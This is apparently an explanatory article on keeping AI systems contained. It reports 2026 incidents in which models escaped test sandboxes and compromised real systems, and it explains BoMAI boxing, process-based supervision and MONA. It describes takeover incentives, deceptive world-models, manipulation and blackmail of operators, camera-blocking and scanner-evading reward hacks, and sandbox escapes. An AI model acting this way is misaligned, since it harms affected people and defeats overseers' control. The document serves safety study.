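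Here the system would aim to set off the tripwire, whereas an ordinary tripwire has to catch a system that may be trying to avoid it. This is an advantage if training has given the system the intended goal. Conitzer calls the basic argument "anything but watertight". A system might delay its shutdown to prepare for it, build other AI systems to make sure it happens, or choose a destructive way to bring it about. Earlier training to complete every objective might lead the system to finish the useful work first, regardless of the harm to the world. The developer might also overlook a dangerous ability.

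People could also defeat the scheme. When a system shuts itself down, its owners may strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the system, repeating this until it does the job. Or they may come to depend on a system that works well for years before it finds the switch.

Conitzer also doubts a simpler scheme in which people look inside a sealed box only after the system has stopped. The system might leave work there designed to trick them into reactivating it outside the box, if it predicted that someone might look in before the shutdown. The doubt also applies to the counterfactual oracle, because its safety depends on strictly separating the answers people read from the answers that earn a reward.

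### Containment failures in 2026

The boxes in use in 2026 held some of the most capable models, often during cybersecurity tests for which developers had turned off the usual safeguards. Several of these tests affected real computer systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. Anthropic found that the models never stopped trying to solve their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to end the task, and did not attempt to hide evidence. But when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater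 chance of real harm.

Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four cases. The fourth, from January 2026, was not found until August, in transcripts the first scan had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

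The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately gave the model internet access, as was standard for such tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default.

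OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that models in an internal cybersecurity test had got past controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had instructed them to target it.

Claude also took less serious unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form or accessed data it should not have. The company judged the real-world impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

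These incidents show that developers can be wrong about whether a box is closed. Designing a small action space gives no protection if the machine has a connection that nobody knows about. However, the incidents are poor evidence about weak systems in carefully built boxes, because the models were strong and some of the boxes were open.

### How the companies tightened containment

Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Before restarting the tests, it added a classifier, a program that sorts activity into categories, to detect escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If it detects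 either, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also asked outside testers to adopt several rules:

- Cybersecurity tests should run offline by default, connected only to the model itself, and testers should verify this before each evaluation.
- Testers should first have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision and ideally inside another sandbox.
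- They should make sure each exercise is solvable, because a model facing an impossible task often looks for another way to complete it.
- They should write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no access may turn out to be false.

The last rule would have helped in the four incidents where the instructions wrongly described the system as offline. But an instruction only works if the model obeys it, so Anthropic also wants a monitor to watch for violations and end the exercise if one occurs.

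OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It hopes such documents will eventually become safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use, but admits that these are hard to make rigorous for AI.

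OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline training environment that followed. The company had its strongest models attack the barriers, and the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. Such communication is a practical version of the collusion problem that Armstrong and O'Rourke described in theory. Testing with models helps developers find holes before training resumes, but it can't prove that none remain.

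OpenAI also built a central system that, according to its *Control Room*, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself fails. A model writing 100 tokens a second could still produce 3,500 tokens in those 35 seconds, and detecting a problem and deciding to intervene take additional time. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that monitors now read the step-by-step reasoning of models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above in all training and evaluation that involves tools. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the models it watches.

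Even rare escapes matter, because testers run cybersecurity evaluations many thousands of times, as Anthropic points out. If a model left its sandbox in 1% of runs, the chance of at least one escape in 100 independent runs would be about 63%.

Containment does not address why a model tries to get out. Anthropic suspected that flawed training was part of the reason, so it trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems to get a high score. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. Anthropic concluded that extensive reward hacking in training can lead a model to take long series of harmful actions to complete a task, though it does not believe this explains every incident.

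## Removing the reason to reach outside the box

A developer can also try to arrange a system's rewards so that it gains nothing by getting out of the box. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) proposed such a design, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. It is myopic because it counts reward only up to the end of the current episode. The box keeps it from affecting the outside world until the episode is over.

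The design addresses a problem with reinforcement learning. A sufficiently capable agent could earn more reward by seizing control of its reward than by doing its task, and it would then have a reason to disable anyone who might interfere. Hutter had earlier described AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Cohen and colleagues argue that AIXI would eventually seek power over people to secure control of its reward.

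### The room and the door

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints a short text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The computer has no outside connection, and no information can leave the room while the door is shut. When the operator presses the button to leave, the computer ends the episode before the door opens, recording a reward of zero for every remaining step. A time limit ends the episode if nobody presses the button. The next episode starts when an operator returns and the door locks again.

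BoMAI chooses its actions only to raise its reward for the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then all the rewards for that episode are settled. Money, allies or control of a power grid would come too late to raise that reward.

Cohen and colleagues include a human operator to judge work such as a proposed research agenda, not to guard the system. For simpler tasks, they would let a program give the rewards. Because BoMAI's reward comes from the person who reads its output, it has a strong incentive to influence that person, unlike the counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads.

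### A worked example

Suppose an episode has ten steps, each worth up to 1 point, and 100 more episodes will follow. Honest work earns BoMAI 8 points per episode. BoMAI could instead earn 4 points in the first four steps, then persuade the operator to leave and carry out a plan that gives BoMAI control of its future rewards. It would earn nothing for the other six steps, but 10 points in every later episode.

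| Plan | Current episode | 100 later episodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 8 | 800 | 808 |
| Takeover | 4 | 1,000 | 1,004 |

An agent that maximises its lifetime reward chooses the takeover, because it would get 1,004 that way and 808 by working honestly. It would make the same choice with only three later episodes, when the totals would be 34 and 32. If a failed attempt meant no further reward, the agent would still try with 100 episodes to come, provided its chance of success was above about 80 per cent. BoMAI maximises only the current episode's reward, which is 4 for a takeover and 8 for honest work, so it works honestly however many episodes follow.

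This makes BoMAI indifferent to the outside world, which is weaker than making it careful. Suppose it could do the same honest work with or without a remark that would lead to a takeover the following week. Both plans would earn 8 points in the current episode, and the algorithm breaks ties arbitrarily. The protection is that a takeover needs careful planning, which gains BoMAI nothing.

### How BoMAI learns and plans

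BoMAI starts with a huge collection of world-models. Each is a program that takes the history so far and the next action, and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. Each model has a starting weight, or prior, and BoMAI updates the weights by Bayes' rule. If one model gave a 90 per cent chance to what happened and another gave it 30 per cent, the first model's weight triples relative to the second's.

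At the start of episode *i*, BoMAI takes the single most probable model, ν̂ᵢ, and looks for the best policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. The best policy π is the one with the highest value of

V(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ],

where r₁ to rₘ are the rewards for the *m* steps of the episode and ν̂ᵢ supplies the probabilities. The sum stops at *m*, so later episodes do not count.

In some episodes, a second person, called the mentor, chooses the actions instead. BoMAI learns from watching what the mentor does and what happens next. The probability that the mentor takes over episode *i* is

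pᵢ = min{1, η × IGᵢ},

where IGᵢ is the amount of information BoMAI expects to gain and η is a constant that the designers choose. Letting BoMAI explore by itself would be dangerous, because a sufficiently curious agent would eventually try disastrous actions just to find out whether they paid.

### Matching the mentor

The results on BoMAI's performance assume that its collection of world-models includes the true environment and that its collection of possible mentor policies includes the real one. They also assume that its starting uncertainty, measured by the entropy H of the prior, is finite. Under these assumptions, Cohen and colleagues prove that

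E[p₀² + p₁² + p₂² + …] ≤ ηH / (w₁w₂) < ∞,

where w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights of the mentor's true policy and the true environment. BoMAI calls on the mentor often only while it expects to learn a lot, and there is a finite amount to learn. The probability of calling on the mentor therefore falls towards zero.

The mentor may still never be able to retire completely. If the mentor acted in the *i*th episode with probability 1/*i*, the squares of these probabilities would add up to about 1.64, but the mentor could expect to act in about 7 of the first thousand episodes and 14 of the first million. Developers who were satisfied with BoMAI's work could dismiss the mentor but would lose the guarantee of further improvement.

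The second result compares the expected reward per episode of BoMAI and the mentor:

lim inf (as *i* → ∞) of [Vᵢ(BoMAI) − Vᵢ(mentor)] ≥ 0, with probability 1.

For any margin, BoMAI falls short of the mentor by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes. The proof first shows that BoMAI's predictions become accurate for both its own policy and the mentor's. Once it can value both policies correctly, it will not choose one worse than the mentor's.

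Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence because it holds for any task the rewards can express. The theorem guarantees only the mentor's level, but they conjecture that BoMAI will do far better, since people probably learn only a small part of what their observations could teach them. Given enough data on cancer, for instance, BoMAI might propose groundbreaking research even if the mentor knew little about the disease.

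### Rewards stored in silicon

The argument about the door describes how BoMAI's rewards really work, but BoMAI acts on its world-model's predictions. When the operator leaves, the episode's rewards are in the computer's memory, where someone could later change them.

One world-model might treat the reward as the number the operator enters, and another as the number in a certain memory cell, including any later changes. The two make identical predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory, so BoMAI cannot tell from ordinary experience which is right. But if it plans with the second model, it has a reason to trick the operator into having someone alter the cell after the operator leaves. In the worked example, it might expect the takeover to turn the current episode's 4 points into 10, which is more than the 8 it would get for honest work.

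Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI favour the first model by penalising models for the memory they use during an episode. Each model has unlimited memory for its calculations between episodes, but only ℓ cells while predicting an episode's observations and rewards. Its starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is ½, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts with about a millionth of the weight it would have without them.

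The first model can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode and afterwards use its unlimited memory to compute what happened there. Waiting doesn't make it less accurate, because nothing gets through the walls during the episode. Before it can predict the reward, the second model has to compute how the operator's later actions will affect the memory cell, and this should take extra cells.

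### The safety theorem and its assumption

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the reward it predicts matches some feature of the real world that does not depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions during the episode. An agent planning with a benign model has no incentive to change the outside world.

The safety theorem rests on what they call the Space Requirements Assumption. If μ is a perfectly accurate model and ν is any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign, then

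Space(ν) > Space(μ),

where Space is the memory a model uses during an episode. The intuition is that modelling the room and the outside world together takes more memory than modelling the room alone. If this holds with probability 1, then

lim (as β → 0) of P(there is an episode after which ν̂ᵢ is always benign) = 1.

By making the memory penalty severe enough, the designers can bring the probability that BoMAI eventually becomes and stays unambitious as close to 1 as they like. The proof starts from the fact that the models BoMAI chooses eventually become accurate. With a severe enough penalty, they probably also end up using no more memory than μ. By assumption, an accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than μ, so BoMAI eventually stops choosing such models.

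However, a severe penalty also reduces the starting weight of the true environment. That weight is in the denominator of the limit on exploration, so reducing it raises the limit, and BoMAI may need the mentor for longer.

### Refinements in 2021

The journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), defines memory more fully by also counting the information a program can store in its internal states. A program with S states and ℓ memory cells now counts as using ℓ + log₂ S cells, so 1,024 states add ten cells. The 2019 paper left part of the prior unspecified and required only that its entropy be finite, whereas the 2021 paper gives a complete formula and proves that the entropy is finite.

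The 2021 paper also describes two ways a model can fail to be benign. Its predicted rewards may depend on the outside world, or they may not correspond to anything recognisable. The assumption has to exclude both, but the intuition about modelling a larger world supports excluding only the first.

Both papers include a small empirical check, using ten simulated tasks from a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning. For each task, Cohen and colleagues found the smallest neural network that performed better than the median. They used the width of its largest hidden layer as a rough measure of memory, and the number of variables describing the task as a measure of the task's size. Widths generally rose with task size, from 20 units for a task with two variables to 400 and 1,600 for two tasks with 24, though a task with three variables needed only 8 units.

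These results suggest that larger environments need larger networks, but the assumption is about adding an outside world to a model that already describes the room. A closer test would compare one environment with another that contains it entirely. The team found no existing data for such a test and did not claim to have settled the question.

### An intractable algorithm and a distant guarantee

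Nobody can run BoMAI as written. To be sure that its hypotheses include the true environment, it would have to consider something like every computable world and simulate the real one in full. Planning is also infeasible. With just 100 possible outputs per step, a ten-step episode has 10²⁰ possible sequences of actions, and BoMAI has far more than 100 possible outputs because each one is a whole passage of text.

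Cohen and colleagues accept this and compare BoMAI to minimax, the exhaustive method for choosing moves in a game. Minimax is also impractical for games like chess, but it came before practical programs such as AlphaZero. In the forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen (2019) suggested replacing the exhaustive planning with a search that samples possible futures. The theorem would no longer cover the resulting system, so researchers would have to check whether the approximation had made it unsafe.

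The guarantee also applies only after some unknown number of episodes, and a disastrous one could come before then. In the discussion of Cohen's post, Paul Christiano said that safety in the limit was easier to achieve than it sounded, assuming nothing went irreversibly wrong in the meantime. A bad model that causes trouble by making false predictions loses weight each time, so it can do this only a finite number of times, but the theorem would still hold if one of those times were a catastrophe.

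Cohen replied that the proof was meant to avoid relying on dangerous trial and error. In the papers, Cohen and colleagues also argue informally that, in the early period, BoMAI should quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrates this. It should learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible for an agent that starts out ignorant, though they call the argument "hand-waving". It would be much less reassuring for a language model that had already been trained on a large part of the internet before anyone put it in the room.

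### World-models that deceive

A world-model could also cause harm by manipulating BoMAI. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised this possibility in the discussion and won the largest of Cohen's prizes for useful comments. The shortest program that predicts the operator well might be a simulation of an alien intelligence that has its own reasons for predicting the operator. Such a world-model could take a treacherous turn inside BoMAI, predicting accurately until the agent trusted it and then giving false predictions chosen to make the agent do something harmful.

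Cohen answered that a program that makes predictions and also decides when to betray BoMAI must be slower than one that only makes predictions. The version of BoMAI under discussion penalised computing time, so it should favour the faster program. Dai replied that the deceptive program might still be shorter, because a few lines describing an intelligent being could replace a long list of prediction methods. Christiano pointed out that the time penalty would have almost no effect for an enormous number of episodes. Cohen then estimated a one-in-five chance that deceptive models would dominate during that period and conceded that this was far too high.

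The published design replaces the time penalty with the memory penalty and no longer needs two of the earlier assumptions or an "amnesia antechamber". Much of the exchange therefore concerns a version that Cohen has replaced, but the underlying question remains. The new theorem excludes deceptive models only if they need more memory than an honest model, and nobody has shown that they do. Watching BoMAI's behaviour would not settle the question either, because a deceptive model can make the same predictions as an honest one until the deception begins.

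### Sealing the room

If information can leave the box during an episode, BoMAI may have a reason to send some out. In the worked example, suppose it could spend the first step contacting an accomplice who then gave it full marks for the other nine. It would earn 9 points, compared with 8 for honest work. Myopia alone would not prevent this, because BoMAI would receive the points before the episode ended.

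Cohen and colleagues describe a room they think a government or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage, which blocks electromagnetic signals. The computer is built into the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the machine. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure, with the operator inside.

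The solid support that holds up the glass box is the hardest part to isolate, because vibrations can travel through it. The design dampens them and adds random noise to hide whatever remains. The team assumes that information can travel only through vibrations, moving matter, light or gravitational waves, and that the operator can't start a nuclear reaction using only their body and clothes. They also consider whether someone outside could track the operator's movements by the neutrinos the operator's body blocks, but a typical person blocks only one every few years.

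One commenter on Cohen's post would not trust even this room with a superintelligent system, because people may not know every way information can travel. The commenter thought the real protection was that manipulating the operator would be easier than escaping, so BoMAI would never try to escape. Cohen disagreed, saying that BoMAI lacks outside goals only if the box is secure. Cohen was willing to rely on the known laws of physics and said people should shut BoMAI down if they discovered a new kind of signal.

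The commenter's argument also implies, awkwardly, that the safest operator would be one who was easy to manipulate. Cohen's position avoids this implication but requires far more isolation than the software barriers that AI companies relied on in 2026 could provide.

### What the operator carries out

BoMAI is useful only if the operator takes something out of the room, but it has an incentive to make its answers convincing whether or not they are true. If a false but impressive answer would earn 10 points and honest work would earn 8, it will give the false answer. In Dai's example, an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If they do, BoMAI earns more by saying no, because the operator would otherwise leave and end the rewards.

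Cohen and colleagues reply that this kind of deception is not an existential danger, so people can correct it through trial and error. Suppose an operator takes a convincing cancer proposal out of the room and tests show that it is wrong. The operators learn from this, and in a later episode they can ask for the best argument against the next proposal. Dai objected, and Cohen conceded, that the counter-argument would also be designed to sound good, so people might have to search an exponentially large tree of arguments and replies.

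Dai also worried that BoMAI might win high rewards by converting the operator to a persuasive but harmful set of ideas, which the operator would then spread. Cohen thought such a catastrophe unlikely, because BoMAI would be trying to please only the operator and would have no reason to make the ideas spread. A second person could also watch the operator and end the episode at any sign of manipulation. Dai answered that if people kept blocking each form of manipulation and trying again, they would be more likely to eventually encounter a catastrophic one. This objection is serious because trial and error works only if people can survive every mistake.

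BoMAI could also blackmail the operator by threatening to cause harm outside the box unless it got a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. Cohen and colleagues point out that it can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This defense fails if the operator mistakes a harmful plan for good advice.

The 2021 paper proposes two variants meant to produce answers that are correct as well as convincing. In one, two AI systems in the room argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question. The operator's verdict decides which system earns the reward, and both lose if the door opens early. Cohen and colleagues hope that an intelligent opponent will expose false arguments, though Dai had noted in the earlier discussion that a losing system could accuse the other of manipulating the judge.

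The other variant replaces the reward with a measure of how well the operator predicts events. At the end of an episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters a probability *c* that it will happen. The system's score is log *c* if the event happens and log(1 − *c*) if it doesn't. With natural logarithms, a 90 per cent prediction scores about −0.1 if it is right and −2.3 if it is wrong, so misleading the operator usually lowers the score. The system learns from a record of how past events turned out. Its world-model treats future entries in that record as independent of its actions, so according to that model, rigging events can't raise its score. This variant still needs the box, because otherwise the system could raise its score by gaining power and replacing the operator with someone or something better at prediction.

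## Training on approved steps instead of outcomes

BoMAI can't affect anything outside the room until its episode ends, so it can't do work that requires interacting with the world partway through. Process-based training is less strict because it boxes the system only while it thinks. Between those periods, people or simple programs carry out the steps it proposes, but the results are never used to train it.

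### The audit loop

Byrnes pieced the procedure together from Karnofsky's explanations. It is a loop with four stages:

1. The system thinks in the box for up to a set time. It can use a scratchpad and a stored copy of the internet, but it can't send data out or talk to anyone.
2. It proposes a step that it can't take inside the box. This may be a suggestion for people, or an exact instruction for a simple script, such as sending a certain email to a certain address.
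3. For a small fraction of proposals, the developers pause everything and audit the proposal before anyone acts on it. The auditor judges how reasonable it looks, perhaps by comparing it with other proposals the system makes from the same starting point.
4. The developers update the system based on this judgement, but the update reaches back only to the end of the previous step.

Much of the protection comes from limiting what each update can reinforce. Suppose that in step 3 the system flatters a supplier by email, and the supplier sends confidential data that make the proposal in step 9 look excellent. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give the flattery some of the credit for step 9. Here, the developers treat everything up to the end of step 8 as fixed and reinforce only the thinking that came after it, all of which happened in the box.

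The audit loop addresses a gradual kind of failure. A system might do slightly better at its task by acquiring money, influence or computing power. If nobody noticed, training would reinforce the behaviour, and the system would become bolder and more skilled at it until it could escape control. Byrnes agrees that the audit loop prevents this. The loop is not meant to prevent a treacherous turn by a system that has never sought power before.

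The audits train the system but do not prevent it from taking harmful steps. If a project has 5,000 steps and the developers audit 1 per cent of them, they score 50 and the other 4,950 go ahead unexamined. Byrnes points out that this is not boxing in the usual sense, because a script can carry out the system's instructions without anyone looking at them first. To stop harmful steps, developers need a separate check on every action.

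### The lidar project

Byrnes illustrates the loop with a project to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to measure distances. The system thinks about the request and prints its first step, which is to list the kinds of car lidar and the parts each needs. It thinks again and prints step 1.1, which is to search every relevant paper and patent and group them by technical approach. Step 1.1.1 breaks the search down further, and so on. An auditor occasionally picks a printout at random and scores it.

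Suppose the system later proposes emailing a manufacturer to ask the price of 10,000 laser diodes. The auditor considers whether knowing the price would help, whether the quantity makes sense and whether the email would reveal anything confidential. The score is final before the email goes out, so it does not rise if the manufacturer offers a low price or fall if nobody replies.

Byrnes compares a system trained this way to someone who believes, while writing each email, that the world will end just before it is sent, and that the boss will then judge the email at the gates of heaven. The world doesn't end, but the writer believes the same thing about the next email. This differs from a bored employee, who doesn't care about the project but still knows that the manufacturer may write back and that there will be a meeting next week. The system has a reason to consider an email's consequences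 only because the boss may have considered them too.

### Ought's version and the hidden process

Stuhlmüller and Byun described a different version in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They would break a long task into short ones, each of which makes sense on its own, and train a system on human demonstrations and feedback for each short task. Their example is finding out whether to take iron supplements. One part of the system would clarify the question and another would search for studies. Others would check whether each study was a randomised trial, whether its participants resembled the person asking, and whether it had a high risk of bias. A final part would summarise the studies that passed.

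People could trust the answer because they understood how the parts fitted together, even if they never learned whether the supplements worked. Stuhlmüller and Byun compare this to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them. They also want to limit how much computation happens out of sight within each part, which leaves a system less room to hide extensive knowledge or plans.

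Karnofsky's version sets no such limit on hidden thinking inside the box, which Byrnes at first found baffling. If the auditors see only the printouts, each printout is the outcome of a hidden process, and calling the method "process-based" is "almost a shell game". The system may print that it is about to search for patents, but this doesn't show what it was thinking when it wrote that or what it will think about next. It could spend the hidden period planning an escape and then print a plea for help to whoever is reading.

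The objection is correct about what people can see. But Karnofsky's version depends on keeping the system in the box while it thinks and never rewarding it for what its actions achieve outside, neither of which requires seeing the process. Byrnes came to accept this, but still worries that training with long periods of hidden thinking would reward skills, such as setting goals for itself and predicting how an auditor will react, that a system could also use for a harmful plan. Shorter periods would ease this worry, but Byrnes doubts that a system allowed only a little thought per step could do much of value.

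Ought's version is easier to inspect but harder to maintain. Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge that developers can almost always improve a system on any single measure by training all its parts together on the final result. The parts then adapt to one another, and soon nobody can tell what each one does. A team under pressure to speed up its lidar research would be tempted to train its system this way.

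### MONA's objective

MONA turns the audit loop into a mathematical objective. Let Iᵢ be the immediate reward for step *i*, such as a point for finishing the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximises

E[Iᵢ + γIᵢ₊₁ + γ²Iᵢ₊₂ + …],

where E is the average over what might happen and the sum runs to the end of the episode. The discount γ is between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, for example, a point that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35.

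A purely myopic agent maximises only Iᵢ, which is the same as setting γ to 0. Such an agent is usually useless for long tasks, because most steps earn nothing by themselves. Listing the kinds of lidar doesn't make a sensor cheaper. MONA therefore adds an approval reward Aᵢ, the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later on, and trains the agent to maximise

Iᵢ + Aᵢ.

An agent trained this way can still carry out a plan with hundreds of steps, but the foresight comes from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues contrast this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the foresight comes from the training algorithm, which reinforces early steps that lead to high rewards later, whether or not anyone understands why they do. A MONA agent may still use strategies that no person would have thought of, if it can explain them well enough for the overseer to approve.

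The term "process supervision" can cause confusion here because OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* uses it for feedback on each step of a model's written reasoning. Such feedback concerns what the reward measures, while MONA also limits how far back a reward can credit earlier steps. If a developer scores every step but still trains the system to maximise the total, an early step can get credit for making high scores easier to achieve on later steps. Farquhar and colleagues warn that such training rewards a process that looks good and also achieves a high final score, so it can still teach the system to cheat undetected.

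### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem about causal diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get a higher score by controlling that thing directly. In a diagram with one decision, the agent has this incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to something that counts towards the agent's score.

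Call the action aᵢ and the state it leads to sᵢ. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward counts towards the score, and a path leads to each one:

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → Iⱼ.

The agent therefore has an incentive to control every state and reward for the rest of the episode. If one of those states is that the camera checking its work is blocked, the agent has a reason to block the camera.

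Under MONA, only the immediate reward Iᵢ and the approval Aᵢ count toward the agent's objective. The paths aᵢ → sᵢ → Iᵢ and aᵢ → sᵢ → Aᵢ give the agent an incentive to control both of these and the immediate state sᵢ. No path leads from a later state to any of the three, so the agent has no incentive to control what comes later.

Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by making the overseer believe that a bad step will turn out well. The theorem also assumes that no arrow runs from later states to the approval. An overseer who waits to see what happens before giving a score adds an arrow from sᵢ₊₁ to Aᵢ, which again gives the agent a reason to control later states.

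### Two boxes and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues built a simulated world called Camera Dropbox that is small enough for researchers to follow the arithmetic. An agent moves around a grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole in one corner. Its designers want it to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box it gets into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. If it first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can get both boxes into the hole before the episode ends.

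Suppose an honest run takes 10 steps and the two-box hack takes 20. The honest run earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, and the hack earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80. Without discounting, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the hack because it earns twice as much.

MONA trains the agent only on how each step scores when the agent takes it. Suppose the overseer bases its approval of a step on how well an honest agent could do from the resulting position. After a good first step, an honest agent would need 9 more steps, so the approval is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. The first step towards blocking the camera leads the wrong way, and an honest agent would need 11 more steps from there, so the approval is 1 − 0.11 = 0.89.

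| First step | Immediate reward | Later reward on that route | Total under ordinary training | Approval | Total under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the hole | −0.01 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Towards blocking the camera | −0.01 | 1.81 | 1.80 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

MONA reinforces the step towards the hole. The overseer doesn't need to know about the camera trick, because pushing a box the wrong way looks like a waste of time. The second point of reward arrives too late to affect the score for that step.

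MONA protects against the hack by not teaching the agent the steps that lead up to it, but it would not prevent the final push. If the agent found the camera already blocked and the second box beside the hole, pushing the box in would immediately earn a reward of 0.99, and the agent would do it unless the overseer's disapproval outweighed that reward.

The margin between the two first steps is also only 0.02, so an overseer whose scores were slightly off would sometimes prefer the wrong one. Such random errors would not necessarily favour the hack over other detours. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) suggested to Lindner, one of the method's developers, that a tie is more worrying. In the coding task where a model writes its own tests, easy tests can be just as correct as thorough ones. If the overseer scored only correctness, MONA would not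 train the model to avoid easy tests, and the result would depend on which kind it already tended to write.

Lindner replied that the language model probably graded thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. Lindner expects human overseers to behave similarly, because preparations for a hack usually look odd even to someone who can't say what is wrong with them. This is plausible for blocking a camera, but less reassuring when the preparation looks like ordinary work, as an easy test does.

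Farquhar and colleagues also give a less artificial example. An agent trained to make money on a computer discovers that it can send ransomware, malicious software that locks people's files until they pay, but a program that scans outgoing code catches the ransomware. Under ordinary training, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because this makes more money later. Under MONA, compressing the code brings no extra reward unless the overseer thinks it is useful, even if the overseer has never considered that trick.

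### How long a step should be

A step can be one reply in a conversation, one request to a website or an hour of work. Developers using MONA must choose the step's length, which matters because the method doesn't prevent hacks that fit inside a single step. Lindner recommends the longest step in which developers believe the system can't cause a catastrophe or set up something they can't undo. For example, they might stop a research agent after an hour and judge whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result.

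Longer steps give the system more room both to find a good approach and to cheat. An hour-long step might be safe for a model that can only edit text files, but far too long for one that could break into another company's servers in ten minutes. Steps would therefore need to get shorter as systems become more capable, unless overseers also get better at judging long ones. Lindner would set the limit by reasoning about possible attacks and testing the overseers. Much of chatbots' training is already close to MONA, because developers usually optimise each reply separately for human approval.

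Developers can also keep the steps short but count rewards over the next few steps, plus the overseer's approval of the position reached at the end. This gives a range of methods between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. In the example with the boxes, an agent that counted rewards over 20 steps would include both points and learn the hack, while an agent that counted only one step would not.

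Counting more steps usually makes an agent more capable and more likely to cheat, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead scores −91. The one-step agent is lucky, because the choice that looks best immediately is also best in the long run. An agent could find a long hack by similar luck if the preparation happened to score well by itself, so Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a given horizon rules out all longer hacks.

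### Who approves, and on what basis

Approval can come from a person, a formula, a language model or a research team. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing it, roughly from safest to least safe. The ranking depends mainly on how much the approval is influenced by the results the agent would actually achieve.

| Basis for approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task personally and asks whether the step would help | Rejects good steps that the overseer couldn't follow up |
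| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | The overseer may be persuaded or mistaken |
| The overseer asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from cheating |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality and scores the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
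| The agent finishes the task in a simulator and the overseer scores the result | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality and the overseer scores the result | This is ordinary reinforcement learning again |

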